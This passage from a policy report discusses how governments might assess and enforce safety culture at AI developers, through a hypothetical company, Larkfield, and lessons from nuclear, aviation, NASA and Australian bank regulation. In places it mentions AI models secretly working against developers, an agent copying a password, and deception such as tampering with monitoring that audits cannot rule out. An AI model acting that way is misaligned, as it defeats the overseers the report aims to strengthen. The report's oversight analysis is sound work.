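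A developer may change its models every few weeks, and some findings go out of date that fast. A finding about how a team of AI agents behaves should expire when the company changes the model or its permissions. A finding about a procedure, such as how staff seal a test environment, can last until somebody rewrites the procedure or reassigns the people who carry it out, but for no longer than perhaps six months. Findings about human culture last longer, and the NRC's 12-month limit seems reasonable for them unless the company has doubled in size or replaced its leaders.

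Only favorable findings should expire automatically. If inspectors find that reviewers dismiss alerts too quickly, releasing a new model does not fix the problem, so the finding should stay open until the company shows that it has changed. Otherwise a developer could clear its record by releasing models faster. Annual visits alone would catch problems far too slowly. If each visit had a 50% chance of catching a fault, the fault would go undetected for 18 months on average, and a company that released a model every six weeks would release 13 in that time.

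### What reactors have that AI developers lack

The United States has more than 90 power reactors. Most are variations on two basic designs, and they change slowly, so an inspector can learn from one plant what to look for at the next. The 15 years of data behind the cultural tags cover roughly 1,500 reactor-years, which five AI developers would take 300 years to match. An AI agency therefore can't wait until it has enough data to determine statistically which warning signs matter. It will have to borrow some from other industries and revise them after each incident.

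Engineers also understand reactor failures well enough to estimate how much a broken pump adds to the chance of core damage, and the NRC's colors depend on such estimates. Nobody can calculate how much a skipped test adds to the chance of a catastrophe at an AI developer. An inspector could instead grade a finding by how many other safeguards were still in place. A fault would be minor if three other checks would have caught it, and serious if only luck prevented harm. This method is cruder, and it can mislead if the remaining safeguards share a weakness.

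The NRC can also defend lighter inspection by pointing to 25 years of improving results. AI developers have no comparable record, and a year without incidents at a company with entirely new models is weak evidence about the next year.

### Three minor findings

Suppose a resident inspector arrives at Larkfield the following year. In September, the inspector finds that engineers started a cybersecurity exercise without checking whether its network was sealed, although it was. In October, a monitor flags an AI agent for copying a password, and a reviewer dismisses the alert after nine seconds. The password turns out to be a dummy. In November, Larkfield publishes a system card that leaves out a known weakness, and corrects the card the next day.

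The inspector grades all three findings as minor. They involve different teams, nobody was harmed, and Larkfield fixed each one quickly. If the inspector had to show an actual impact before recording a problem, as reactor inspectors have had to since 2026, the first two findings would probably not have been recorded.

When the inspector asks each team who should have caught the mistake, they all name the same group of four people, which was responsible for checking networks, reviewing alerts and reading system cards. In July, Larkfield had moved two of the four to a product launch without reducing the group's duties. The inspector tags all three findings "too few safety staff".

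When an agency counts such tags, it needs to consider how many findings it has. If it uses eight equally common tags, the chance that three findings all share a tag by coincidence is 1 in 64. With 12 findings, at least one tag will appear three or more times by coincidence about 93% of the time. A rule of "three matching tags" would therefore penalize companies whose inspectors recorded the most findings. At Larkfield, the staffing records support the tags, so the agency has good reason to move the company to closer scrutiny.

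Four inspectors from outside the resident team spend two weeks reviewing the work the group should have done since July. They find that it skipped 51 of 140 required checks. One of the skipped checks was on a test environment connected to the internet.

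## Combining the evidence into a judgment

By December the agency has four kinds of evidence about Larkfield, and they conflict. The company's written procedures are good. A fifth of the staff who answered the survey said they would be afraid to raise a safety concern. Testers told interviewers that grades tend to fall in launch weeks, and inspectors found that an overstretched group had skipped 51 of 140 required checks. An official now has to decide from this evidence whether Larkfield is capable of safe work.

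### When the sources disagree

Scoring each source of evidence and averaging the scores can hide the most important fault. Suppose a serious warning delays a launch only if four steps work: a tester logs it, a manager does not downgrade it, the release committee reads it, and the chair moves the launch date. If managers downgrade 70% of serious warnings and the other three steps always work, the steps work 82.5% of the time on average, but only 30% of serious warnings delay a launch.

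An agency does better to compare the sources one trait at a time and ask how they could all be accurate. Larkfield's procedure lets any tester grade a failure "serious", and many of its staff would be afraid to raise a concern. Both statements can be true, and together they show that Larkfield has a sound procedure that people are afraid to use. The agency then knows that rewriting the procedure again won't help. The experts who reviewed Boeing in 2023 reached one of their main conclusions this way, by comparing the safety program that executives described with the one that employees recognized.

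Other disagreements mean only that one source is wrong. The assessor needs a further check to find out.

| Disagreement | Possible explanations | A check that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Good procedures, fearful staff | People avoid the procedures, or a pay dispute has soured their answers | Ask staff about the last concerns they raised and look for them in the log |
| Favorable survey, bad records | Staff haven't noticed the problem, or the work is good and the record-keeping poor | Have an engineer repeat some of the tests |
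| Good records, critical interviews | Managers settle matters before anyone writes them down, or a few people have a grievance | Interview randomly chosen colleagues about the same launch |
| Poor paperwork, careful work | The company handles problems by talking, or the inspector saw a good week | Return in a launch week without notice |

Evidence deserves more weight when it goes against the interests of whoever supplied it. A memo in which Larkfield's managers admit to cutting tests short is much stronger evidence than one in which they praise the tests. Traces of past events, such as an edit history, should usually count for more than opinions about the company, though the assessor may need those opinions to interpret the traces.

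Even assessors with very good access may not reach a clear answer. After its autumn 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain about it. Fear within an organization is harder to measure than the pace of research, which is at least partly measurable.

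### A calculation with invented figures

Some arithmetic helps to show how much two methods can add to each other. Suppose that 30% of developers are dysfunctional. A staff survey flags 60% of the dysfunctional ones and, wrongly, 20% of the sound ones. A records review flags 70% and 15%. All of these figures are invented. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, 1,000 developers would divide up like this:

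| Result | Dysfunctional | Sound | Chance that a developer with this result is dysfunctional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag a problem | 126 | 21 | 86% |
| Only the records review does | 84 | 84 | 50% |
| Only the survey does | 54 | 119 | 31% |
| Neither does | 36 | 476 | 7% |

The top row comes from multiplying the rates for the two flags. Of the 300 dysfunctional developers, 60% × 70% = 42% get both flags, which is 126 developers. Of the 700 sound ones, 20% × 15% = 3% get both, which is 21. So 126 of the 147 developers with both flags, or 86%, are dysfunctional.

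A bad survey with clean records barely changes the agency's estimate, moving it from 30% to 31%. Such a disagreement is often the finding itself, but the calculation can't show this because it reduces each method to a yes or no and discards what the staff said. An assessor who knows that the frightened staff all work on launches, and has the launch files, has far more information than the table contains.

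Now suppose that staff at dysfunctional companies hide their views, so the survey detects only 25% of those companies. The chance of dysfunction after two clear results is then 12% instead of 7%. It would be 13% after a clear records review with no survey, so the survey adds almost no information. Its favorable result would still look reassuring in a summary.

The assumption of independence is also wrong in practice. A manager who frightens testers into silence keeps problems out of both the survey and the log. A company that expects a visit will prepare both its staff and its files. An assessor who has just read a damning file may interpret a harmless interview as a sign of trouble. If the two methods' results overlapped as much as these rates allow, two flags would mean a 63% chance of dysfunction instead of 86%, and two clear results would leave a 14% chance instead of 7%. The records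 review alone gives 67% and 13%, so the agency would have paid for a survey that added almost nothing. The agency can reduce the overlap by having different people assess each source and write down their conclusions before comparing them.

Nobody has measured error rates for assessments of AI developers. To measure how often a survey catches dysfunctional companies, researchers would first need a list of companies known from another source to be dysfunctional. Estimating a 60% detection rate to within ten percentage points would take about 92 such companies, and there are only about five leading developers. The starting figure of 30% is equally uncertain. If 10% of developers were dysfunctional, two flags would imply a 61% chance of dysfunction, and if half were, 93%. An agency should therefore leave such percentages out of its report and use the arithmetic only to see which further evidence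 would change its judgment.

### Grade, profile or statement of fitness

A single grade is easy to publish and compare, and a company that gets a D will feel some pressure to improve. But like any average, it can hide important differences. Two developers could both get a C, one because it is mediocre at everything and the other because it is excellent except that nobody there can stop a launch.

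A profile reports each trait separately, for instance by marking the eight indicators for an AI developer as present, absent or not established. Inspectors and the company itself will find this the most useful form because it shows where the problems are. But a minister deciding whether to sign a contract still has to weigh the eight results against each other, and people who disagree about the decision can each quote only the results that support their view.

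The third form is a plain statement that the developer is fit, fit with conditions, or unfit. This answers the government's question as long as it names an activity. Larkfield could be fit to supply a writing assistant but unfit to run exercises in which its models practice breaking into networks. But any assessor who wants to avoid a dispute will be drawn to "fit with conditions". The agency can resist this by deciding beforehand which gaps rule out a finding of "fit", such as having nobody with the power to halt a release. The best combination seems to be a statement of fitness supported by the profile, with no overall grade.

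Assessors should also distinguish a developer that is unfit from one that has not been shown to be fit. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and did not think that the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. An assessor can reach such a verdict without showing that the risk is high. This would be enough to refuse a contract in US procurement, where the company has to show that it is responsible, but a regulator that wants to block a release may have to prove more.

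### Four levels of assurance

Readers of a judgment also need to know how thoroughly the assessors investigated. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of frontier developers. The dates below are their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration and access | What it can catch | What it can't rule out | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model from outside, company statements, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Now |
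| 2: moderate | Months at least; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, sample logs, decision records, interviews across teams | Sloppiness; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to models, any process and all relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
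| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, several independently chosen teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes level 3 as very difficult at present and level 4 as infeasible, though level 4 might one day be used to verify a treaty between the US and China. Its cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. NASA paid SpaceX $5 million for one culture review, so the lower estimates may be too low for a serious study of an organization.

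An audit's level describes how much confidence the audit justifies, and a thorough audit can justify high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. Companies will be tempted to advertise "level 3" as if it were a safety grade, so the agency should always state the level and the finding in the same sentence.

A level 1 audit is close to useless for judging an organization because it largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. It would miss the lowered grade at Larkfield, which a level 2 team could find if that release was in its sample. The paper lists a safety culture assessment across the whole company only at level 3, where it also requires that someone other than the developer pay the auditors. If developers pay the auditors they are hiring under the White House accord, those audits can't reach level 3, no matter how good the auditors' access is.

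Since January, developers have given outsiders much more access. Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment and desks in its offices, though it can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the work but pointed out that it fell short of the "employee-level access" that Sam Altman had pledged in September.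 Apollo agrees, and its head of research said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

One of Apollo's terms would badly hamper an assessment of the organization. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under that rule, an assessor could not report what Larkfield's tester said about the manager's question on the tester's word alone. Apollo may, however, say when OpenAI has declined to attest to something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential.

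These pilots have some features of level 2, including months of access and conversations with staff. But they mostly examine models and the systems that monitor them, and nobody appears to have piloted an assessment of how a whole developer makes decisions. The technical tools for the highest levels are still at the research stage. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed some of them in May, including cryptographic proofs and sensors that could help outsiders verify what a company's computers are doing (FAR.AI, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026)).

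### Hindsight, ritual and style

Some critics doubt that anyone can make this kind of judgment. After an accident, investigators nearly always discover ignored warnings, rushed tests and staff who felt unheard. They might find the same things at companies that never had an accident, because most large companies have them. Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge a decision. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave people descriptions of decisions, many of them medical, that differed only in their outcomes. People rated the decision-maker's thinking as worse when the outcome was bad.

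The best reply to this objection is that some warning signs do appear before problems. Nuclear plants with many cultural tags were more than twice as likely to need closer scrutiny the next year, and plants with poor survey scores in 2010 tended to have more problems in 2011. But most of these problems were small, and nobody has shown that assessors can tell which organization is heading for a catastrophe. The objection therefore still applies to any agency that claims to predict catastrophes.

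An agency could at least test its own assessors. It could collect the files on pairs of past releases, where one release in each pair led to an incident, and remove everything written after launch. It could then ask an assessor to identify the release that led to the incident. Someone guessing would get 15 or more of 20 pairs right only about 2% of the time. An assessor who does no better than guessing probably shouldn't judge developers from their files.

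Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, criticized auditing more broadly in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can rarely check the work itself, so they check the organization's system for checking its own work, and organizations respond by building systems that are easy to audit. Audits become a ritual that reassures everyone whether or not the work has improved. When an audit fails, people usually demand more auditing. Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. An organization may set up a department to satisfy the auditors and keep them away from its real work, or the audit may change the work itself, so that people do whatever the auditors count.

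Both could easily happen at an AI developer. Brundage and colleagues share some of the worry and propose a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors under government-approved standards. The body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. They also want to measure how often auditors who see the same evidence reach the same conclusion. These measures would expose lazy auditors, but they add another layer of auditing, as Power would have predicted. Two auditors may also agree because they learned the same ritual.

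Power's objection is the strongest of those here. Even Apollo Research, which wants to do this kind of work, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. An agency can't refute the objection in advance, but it can list what each assessment changed, such as a postponed release or a repaired filter, and count the hours that testers spent preparing for it. If the list is still empty after several years, either every developer was sound all along or the assessments are a ritual, and the agency should find out which before continuing.

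Assessors may also judge an organization safe because its people talk fluently about risk and disagree politely. Such people are pleasant to assess, but blunter people may be more careful. NASA made a similar mistake when it trusted Boeing's methods because they were familiar.

To reduce bias in grading records, one person can strip the names and house style from the release files before another grades them against criteria that the agency recorded before anyone saw the evidence. Bias is harder to reduce in interviews and meetings, because nobody can watch a meeting without noticing people's manners. The agency could require assessors to connect every remark about manner to something that happened to a test, a warning or a release. For example, the report would mention that the chair was abrupt only if a tester had dropped an objection because of it.

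### What the written judgment must contain

A judgment that says only "fit with conditions" is of little use to an official who has to rely on it eight months later. The main entries for Larkfield might read as follows:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Releases and test environments, January to December; the team did not examine physical security |
| Assurance level | Moderate: several months of access, original logs, 44 interviews and a staff survey |
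| Evidence refused | Lawyers' notes on the July staffing change, which Larkfield calls privileged; messages between two executives, with no reason given |
| Judgment | Fit with conditions to supply office software; unfit to run cybersecurity exercises |
| Confidence | High that the safety group skipped 51 checks, which inspectors counted themselves; low on whether executives knew |
| Expiry | June 30, or the release of a more capable model if that comes first; adverse findings stay open until Larkfield shows that it has fixed the problem |
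| Company's response | Larkfield accepts the count but says that 20 of the skipped checks duplicated others; the team could confirm this for 12 |

The team should treat the two refusals differently. Legal privilege is an accepted reason for withholding the notes, so the team should report the gap and draw no conclusion from it. But it may assume that the executives' messages would not have helped Larkfield's case. Brundage and colleagues recommend such adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They compare them to financial auditing standards, which require an auditor who can't get enough evidence to qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

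The report should also state who could change it. METR (2026) disclosed that it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text of its report. METR's later report on Anthropic added a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. A government can include a similar table, even when it makes the redactions itself.

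The team should state its confidence in each finding separately, since it may be sure how often something happened but not why. Assessors who disagree should say so in the report rather than agree on vague wording. All assessors should also make a few checkable predictions, such as a 70% chance that Larkfield will skip a required test before its next launch. After a few dozen predictions, the agency would know whether events its assessors rate as 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

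Larkfield should see a draft in time to correct factual errors. The final version should print Larkfield's objections and list every change the team made in response. Jurkovic and colleagues did a brief version of this when they noted that Anthropic's feedback had led to minor changes in wording and method.

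## Acting on the judgment and checking the repair

The agency has concluded that Larkfield is fit, with conditions, to supply office software but unfit to run cybersecurity exercises. It now has to choose a response and then work out whether Larkfield has really changed.

### Eight responses, from mild to severe

| Response | What it could mean at Larkfield | Legal basis | Cost to the government |
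|---|---|---|---|
| Correction plan | Restore the safety group to four people and do the skipped checks by a set date | Contract terms, or a regulator's power to order repairs or accept binding promises | Staff who can tell a good plan from a bad one |
| More inspection | Inspectors attend every launch | An access clause or a statutory inspection power | Fewer inspectors for other companies |
| Limits on use | Agencies use the software for office work only | An agency's own rules; for other customers, a statute or license | Agencies lose useful functions |
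| Payment tied to repair | The agency holds back a fifth of each payment | A contract term agreed before award | A higher price; little leverage if the contract is small |
| Capped output | No more launches than the safety group can check | A statute or license | Slower access to better models |
| Outside monitor | A firm the agency approves reports every three months | A settlement, court order or binding promise | Staff to check the monitor |
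| Suspension | Agencies stop using the model, or a regulator stops its sale | Contract or procurement rules; emergency or market powers | Disrupted services and lawsuits |
| Refusal | No contract, or no approval for the next model | A finding that the company is not responsible, or an approval law | Fewer suppliers |

A buyer can use most of these remedies if it wrote them into the contract. Even without special terms, a US agency can usually cancel a contract, and it can exclude a company from federal contracting for serious misconduct. Federal rules allow exclusion to protect the government but not to punish the company. The agency should base any such step on a finding it recorded before a dispute began. Otherwise, a court may see the step as retaliation, as one did with one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic.

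A regulator needs a statute to act on its judgment. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also make a developer's own promises binding. California can seek penalties under its frontier AI law but can't block a release. The bills in Congress that would let the federal government block one have not passed.

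Bank regulators have more options because banks need a license. Martin (2026), in *Bendigo Bank hit with APRA licence conditions after cyber breach admission*, reports that Australia's bank regulator, APRA, imposed conditions on Bendigo Bank's license days after the bank admitted breaching its obligations over a 2023 cyberattack. Frontier developers need no equivalent license in the US or the EU.

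The agency's response should address the cause of the failure. Larkfield's safety group fell behind after losing two of its four members to a product launch. A fine would not bring them back, but capping Larkfield's activity until it restored the group would give it a reason to. The two who stayed completed 89 of 140 required checks, so the agency could set the cap at roughly 64% of Larkfield's earlier activity. The cap should apply to launches and exercises rather than the number of customers, because even under a customer limit, one bad model could reach thousands of people on its first day.

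### Commonwealth Bank's extra A$1 billion

In 2017, after several damaging incidents at Commonwealth Bank, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) appointed three outsiders to examine the bank's governance and culture. They concluded that financial success had "dulled the senses of the institution", that the bank's system for managing operational risk "worked better on paper than in practice", and that its staff were too collegial to criticize one another enough (APRA, 2018).

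APRA responded by adding A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital, the cushion of shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Unlike with a fine, the bank kept the money, but it could not use it to support more lending. The add-on cut the bank's main capital ratio by 0.27 percentage points to 9.8%, according to *Commonwealth Bank hit by A$1bn op risk add-on*. If shareholders' money costs a bank six percentage points a year more than borrowing, the add-on cost about A$60 million a year at first and A$200 million in total. The bank earned more than A$7 billion a year, so the publicity may have mattered as much as the money.

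The bank also gave APRA a legally binding promise to fix its problems, under section 18A of Australia's Banking Act (APRA, *Enforceable Undertaking*, 2018). Under the terms listed by Commonwealth Bank (2018), it had 60 days to agree with APRA on a plan that set a deadline and named responsible executives for each action. It also had to appoint an independent reviewer, approved by APRA, who would report every three months.

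Progress was slow. *CBA on track to meet prudential inquiry requirements* (Hastie, 2019) reported that the reviewer, Promontory, had accepted 65 of 156 milestones as complete after 15 months. In November 2020 APRA released half of the add-on, after its own checks on risk management, pay and culture supported Promontory's assessment (APRA, 2020). By September 2021 the bank had completed every milestone, and it quoted Promontory's view that the change in the bank's thinking about customers was "little short of transformative" (Commonwealth Bank, 2021). APRA kept the other A$500 million in place for another year while it checked whether the changes would last, then removed it on September 30, 2022 (APRA, 2022).

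Promontory Australia later reviewed whether the repair had lasted, although it had approved the milestones itself. It may have been fair, but it had a reason to find that its earlier approvals were right. APRA's separate checks are therefore better evidence, though APRA's announcements give only their conclusions.

In November 2026 ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator, sued the bank, alleging that it had overcharged about 42,000 business customers by a total of A$8.5 million, or roughly A$200 each (Tchetchenian, 2026, *ASIC sues CBA over alleged $8.5m in hidden business fees*). ASIC has yet to prove this. The case would count against the repair if the overcharging began after 2018, or if staff noticed it and the bank was slow to act, since slowness was one of the inquiry's main criticisms.

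### The cap on the 737 MAX

On January 24, 2024, 19 days after the door plug accident, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred Boeing from increasing 737 MAX production or adding production lines until the agency was "satisfied that the quality control issues uncovered during this process are resolved" (FAA, 2024). This held Boeing to 38 planes a month. Catchpole and Shepardson (2026), in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*, call the cap unprecedented.

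The FAA also gave Boeing 90 days to write a correction plan addressing the findings of a six-week audit of its factories and the expert panel's findings on its safety culture. FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) lists what the plan had to cover, including safety reports from employees, clearer work instructions, and supervision of suppliers. Boeing had to explain how it would measure whether each change worked. Senior FAA officials reviewed Boeing's figures with the company every week.

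The cap often made no difference in its first year. AJC (2025) reported that Boeing built far fewer planes in 2024 than the cap allowed, partly because a strike idled its factories for almost eight weeks. So it is hard to say how much of any improvement came from the cap.

The FAA raised the limit to 42 a month in October 2025, after what Yamat and Funk (2025) describe as extensive reviews of the production lines, and agreed to 47 in May 2026. AviationPros reports that Boeing tested its system at 47 before the final FAA review. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said that the company could not build 57 a month at its main 737 factory "with our current safety and quality processes", which was one reason for opening another line. That decision is better evidence of change than a statement about values, because Boeing accepted a cost to keep those processes.

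The FAA used a cleverer test to decide whether Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates, the final confirmation that a new plane is safe to fly. It had stopped letting Boeing issue them for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). If Boeing's inspectors had been too lenient, the FAA should have found more faults in its own weeks. Over eight months, the FAA found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks, and it returned the job to Boeing in July 2026 (FAA, 2026). The comparison could still mislead if both groups missed the same faults, or if factory workers took more care when they knew the FAA would inspect.

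So far the FAA has not reversed either increase, but Boeing has had little time at the higher rate. Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that Boeing took longer than expected to settle at 47 because wing production lagged. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that in late November the FAA was still finishing an audit that Boeing must pass before it can raise production again or deliver planes from the new line.

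### Starliner's cargo flight

NASA will fly the next Starliner with cargo and no astronauts. According to SpacePolicyOnline, Isaacman said in February 2026 that Starliner would not carry a crew again until NASA had understood and corrected the technical causes of the 2024 failures, fully qualified the propulsion system, and carried out the appropriate recommendations from the investigation.

In February, NASA and Boeing were discussing a Starliner cargo launch as early as April. By late October they had scheduled it for January 2027, according to Emily B's *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (2026). They hope to launch a crew in mid-2028 (Spaceflight Now, *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year*, 2026).

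The cargo flight will test Boeing's changes to keep the thrusters from overheating, but not the whole repair. Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026) reports that Boeing will not finish redesigning the service module's thruster valves or install new thrusters on the crew module until after this flight. Unless NASA adds another flight, the redesigned valves will first go to space with astronauts aboard.

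The investigators of the 2024 flight made 61 recommendations. Some corrective actions from the 2019 flight were still unfinished when the crew launched, so an assessor should ask which recommendations remain open as well as how many NASA has closed.

Nobody can yet say whether the repair has worked. A flight without a crew reveals little by itself about whether engineers now speak up, but it may give an assessor a good opportunity to find out. If a thruster behaves slightly oddly in January, the assessor could see whether managers look for the cause or accept another "unexplained anomaly".

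### Telling repair from display

After a bad finding, a sensible company will improve whatever the assessors measured. The agency should therefore have people who had no part in the first assessment or in approving the correction plan repeat the same measures. If the questions or the sampling method change, the agency can't tell whether the company improved or the test got easier.

The FAA's alternating weeks would adapt well to an AI developer. The agency's engineers could grade a randomly chosen half of Larkfield's test failures without seeing Larkfield's grades. Suppose the agency grades 25% of its half "serious" and Larkfield grades 10% of the other half "serious". That gap would be weak evidence of lenient grading with 40 failures in each half, but strong evidence with 200. Random assignment also avoids a weakness of the FAA's method, because testers would not know who would grade each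 failure.

An assessor learns the most from decisions in which the company had to give something up. The assessor should look for a launch that a competitor's release made urgent, then check whether testers got their full seven days and whether anyone lowered a grade without giving a reason. If no launch has come under pressure since the repair, the assessor should say that the repair is untested.

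The agency needs to wait mainly because companies behave better while someone is watching. Larkfield's head of safety shortened tests before four of five releases. If nothing had changed, the chance of two full-length tests in a row would be only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But Larkfield would know that the agency was examining both releases, so two full-length tests could reflect temporary caution. The agency should also examine releases a year later, without announcing which ones.

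Habits may take years to change. Commonwealth Bank's capital add-on lasted 53 months, and APRA (2024) removed a A$500 million add-on from National Australia Bank after 56. Davis-Besse's owner had to commission annual outside assessments for five years after the reactor restarted. A developer that released a model every six weeks would release about 38 in 53 months.

An AI agency therefore needs restrictions that protect people during the repair, and it should relax them in stages. It could time the stages by launches instead of months. For example, it could lift half of a restriction after three clean launches and the rest after six, provided that at least one launch took place soon after a competitor's release. These numbers are only a starting point.

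### When the government needs the developer

Enforcement is hardest against a company the government can't do without. An agency may have built its daily work around one developer's models, or only one developer may be able to do a particular military or scientific job. The developer will know this, so a threat to cancel the contract will not be very convincing.

APRA and the FAA both faced companies they could hardly close. Their remedies let existing services continue while making growth harder. A government could similarly let a developer keep serving its current models but freeze new releases, or stop it from giving its AI agents wider permissions. The freeze should allow security repairs. If the current models were themselves dangerous, the government would also need to restrict their use and accept the disruption.

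A second supplier makes a government's refusal more believable, as SpaceX did for NASA. NASA OIG reports that NASA spent an extra $17 million to bring forward SpaceX flights in place of Starliner's. That was a small price for being able to refuse, but keeping two suppliers cost much more. The two companies' contracts now exceed $8 billion, and NASA still lacks enough flights to staff the space station through 2030.

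Having two suppliers also helps less if they share a weakness. NASA OIG notes that the station's two current American cargo craft come from different companies but both launch on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. Two AI products may likewise run on the same developer's model or in the same data centers. An agency should check for these shared dependencies before it treats two suppliers as independent. It should also run some real work on the backup system every few months, because prompts and agents that work well on one model may fail on another. Maintaining a backup this way means paying for two systems and testing everything twice.

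With a staged contract, an agency buys a little at first and more only after the company produces evidence. The agency must then avoid committing to more before it has that evidence. NASA's inspector general found in June 2026 that NASA had done so too early with some Starliner flights. Three months later, before the cargo test had flown, NASA announced plans to exercise options for a fifth and a sixth flight. NASA may have good reasons to secure those flights, but doing so gives the test less influence over what it buys. Companies may also charge more for a staged contract, or decline to bid, if they can't count on the later stages.

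Agreeing on conditions in advance means officials don't have to invent a penalty while a service is failing. Larkfield's contract might say that cybersecurity exercises stop within 48 hours if inspectors find that Larkfield skipped more than 5% of required checks, and resume only after a different team confirms that the problem is fixed. Such a rule can be wrong, and a company may manipulate results near the threshold. The contract could let a senior official waive the rule, but only if the official publishes the reasons. APRA's conditions for releasing Commonwealth Bank's capital were easier to check than the FAA's promise to lift the cap when it was "satisfied", because APRA required a completed plan as well as validation by APRA itself.

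If a government has no backup and can't tolerate a freeze, none of this will give it much power over the developer. It should then publish its finding, limit new dependence on the company, and start paying for an alternative, even though that may take years.

### Penalties and hidden problems

Companies may hide problems if reporting them leads to punishment. APRA asked 36 large financial institutions to assess their own risk governance, then imposed the A$500 million add-on in response to weaknesses identified in National Australia Bank's self-assessment. The add-on may have been justified, but another bank could reasonably conclude that it should write a less critical self-assessment next time.

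The opposite worry is that companies ignore findings and face no consequences. BP had not acted on its refinery survey before the Texas City explosion. The Commonwealth Bank inquiry found that, until recently, poor risk outcomes had little effect on senior managers' pay. The bank had identified many of its problems before the inquiry reported, but only the outside inquiry led to a binding plan.

Small fines fail to deter a developer from hiding a fault when reporting it would be expensive. Suppose that reporting a fault would delay a launch and cost Larkfield $50 million, and that inspectors discover one hidden fault in four. If Larkfield cared only about money, it would hide the fault unless the penalty for concealment exceeded $200 million. California's law allows at most $1 million per violation. If inspectors discovered 80% of hidden faults, a penalty above $62.5 million would be enough.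 Giving inspectors better access and protecting staff who report problems can therefore reduce the fine needed, because more hidden faults would be discovered.

US aviation regulators use a partial compromise. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. An AI agency could similarly waive fines for faults that a developer reports quickly and repairs on time. It should penalize missed repair dates, and concealment much more heavily. Some careless companies would avoid fines, but the agency would learn about more faults in time to act on them.

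The agency can't waive every consequence of reporting a fault. If Larkfield reports that a test environment is connected to the internet, the exercise has to stop, and the delay may cost more than any fine. Some incentive to stay quiet will remain, so the agency will still have to search for unreported faults.
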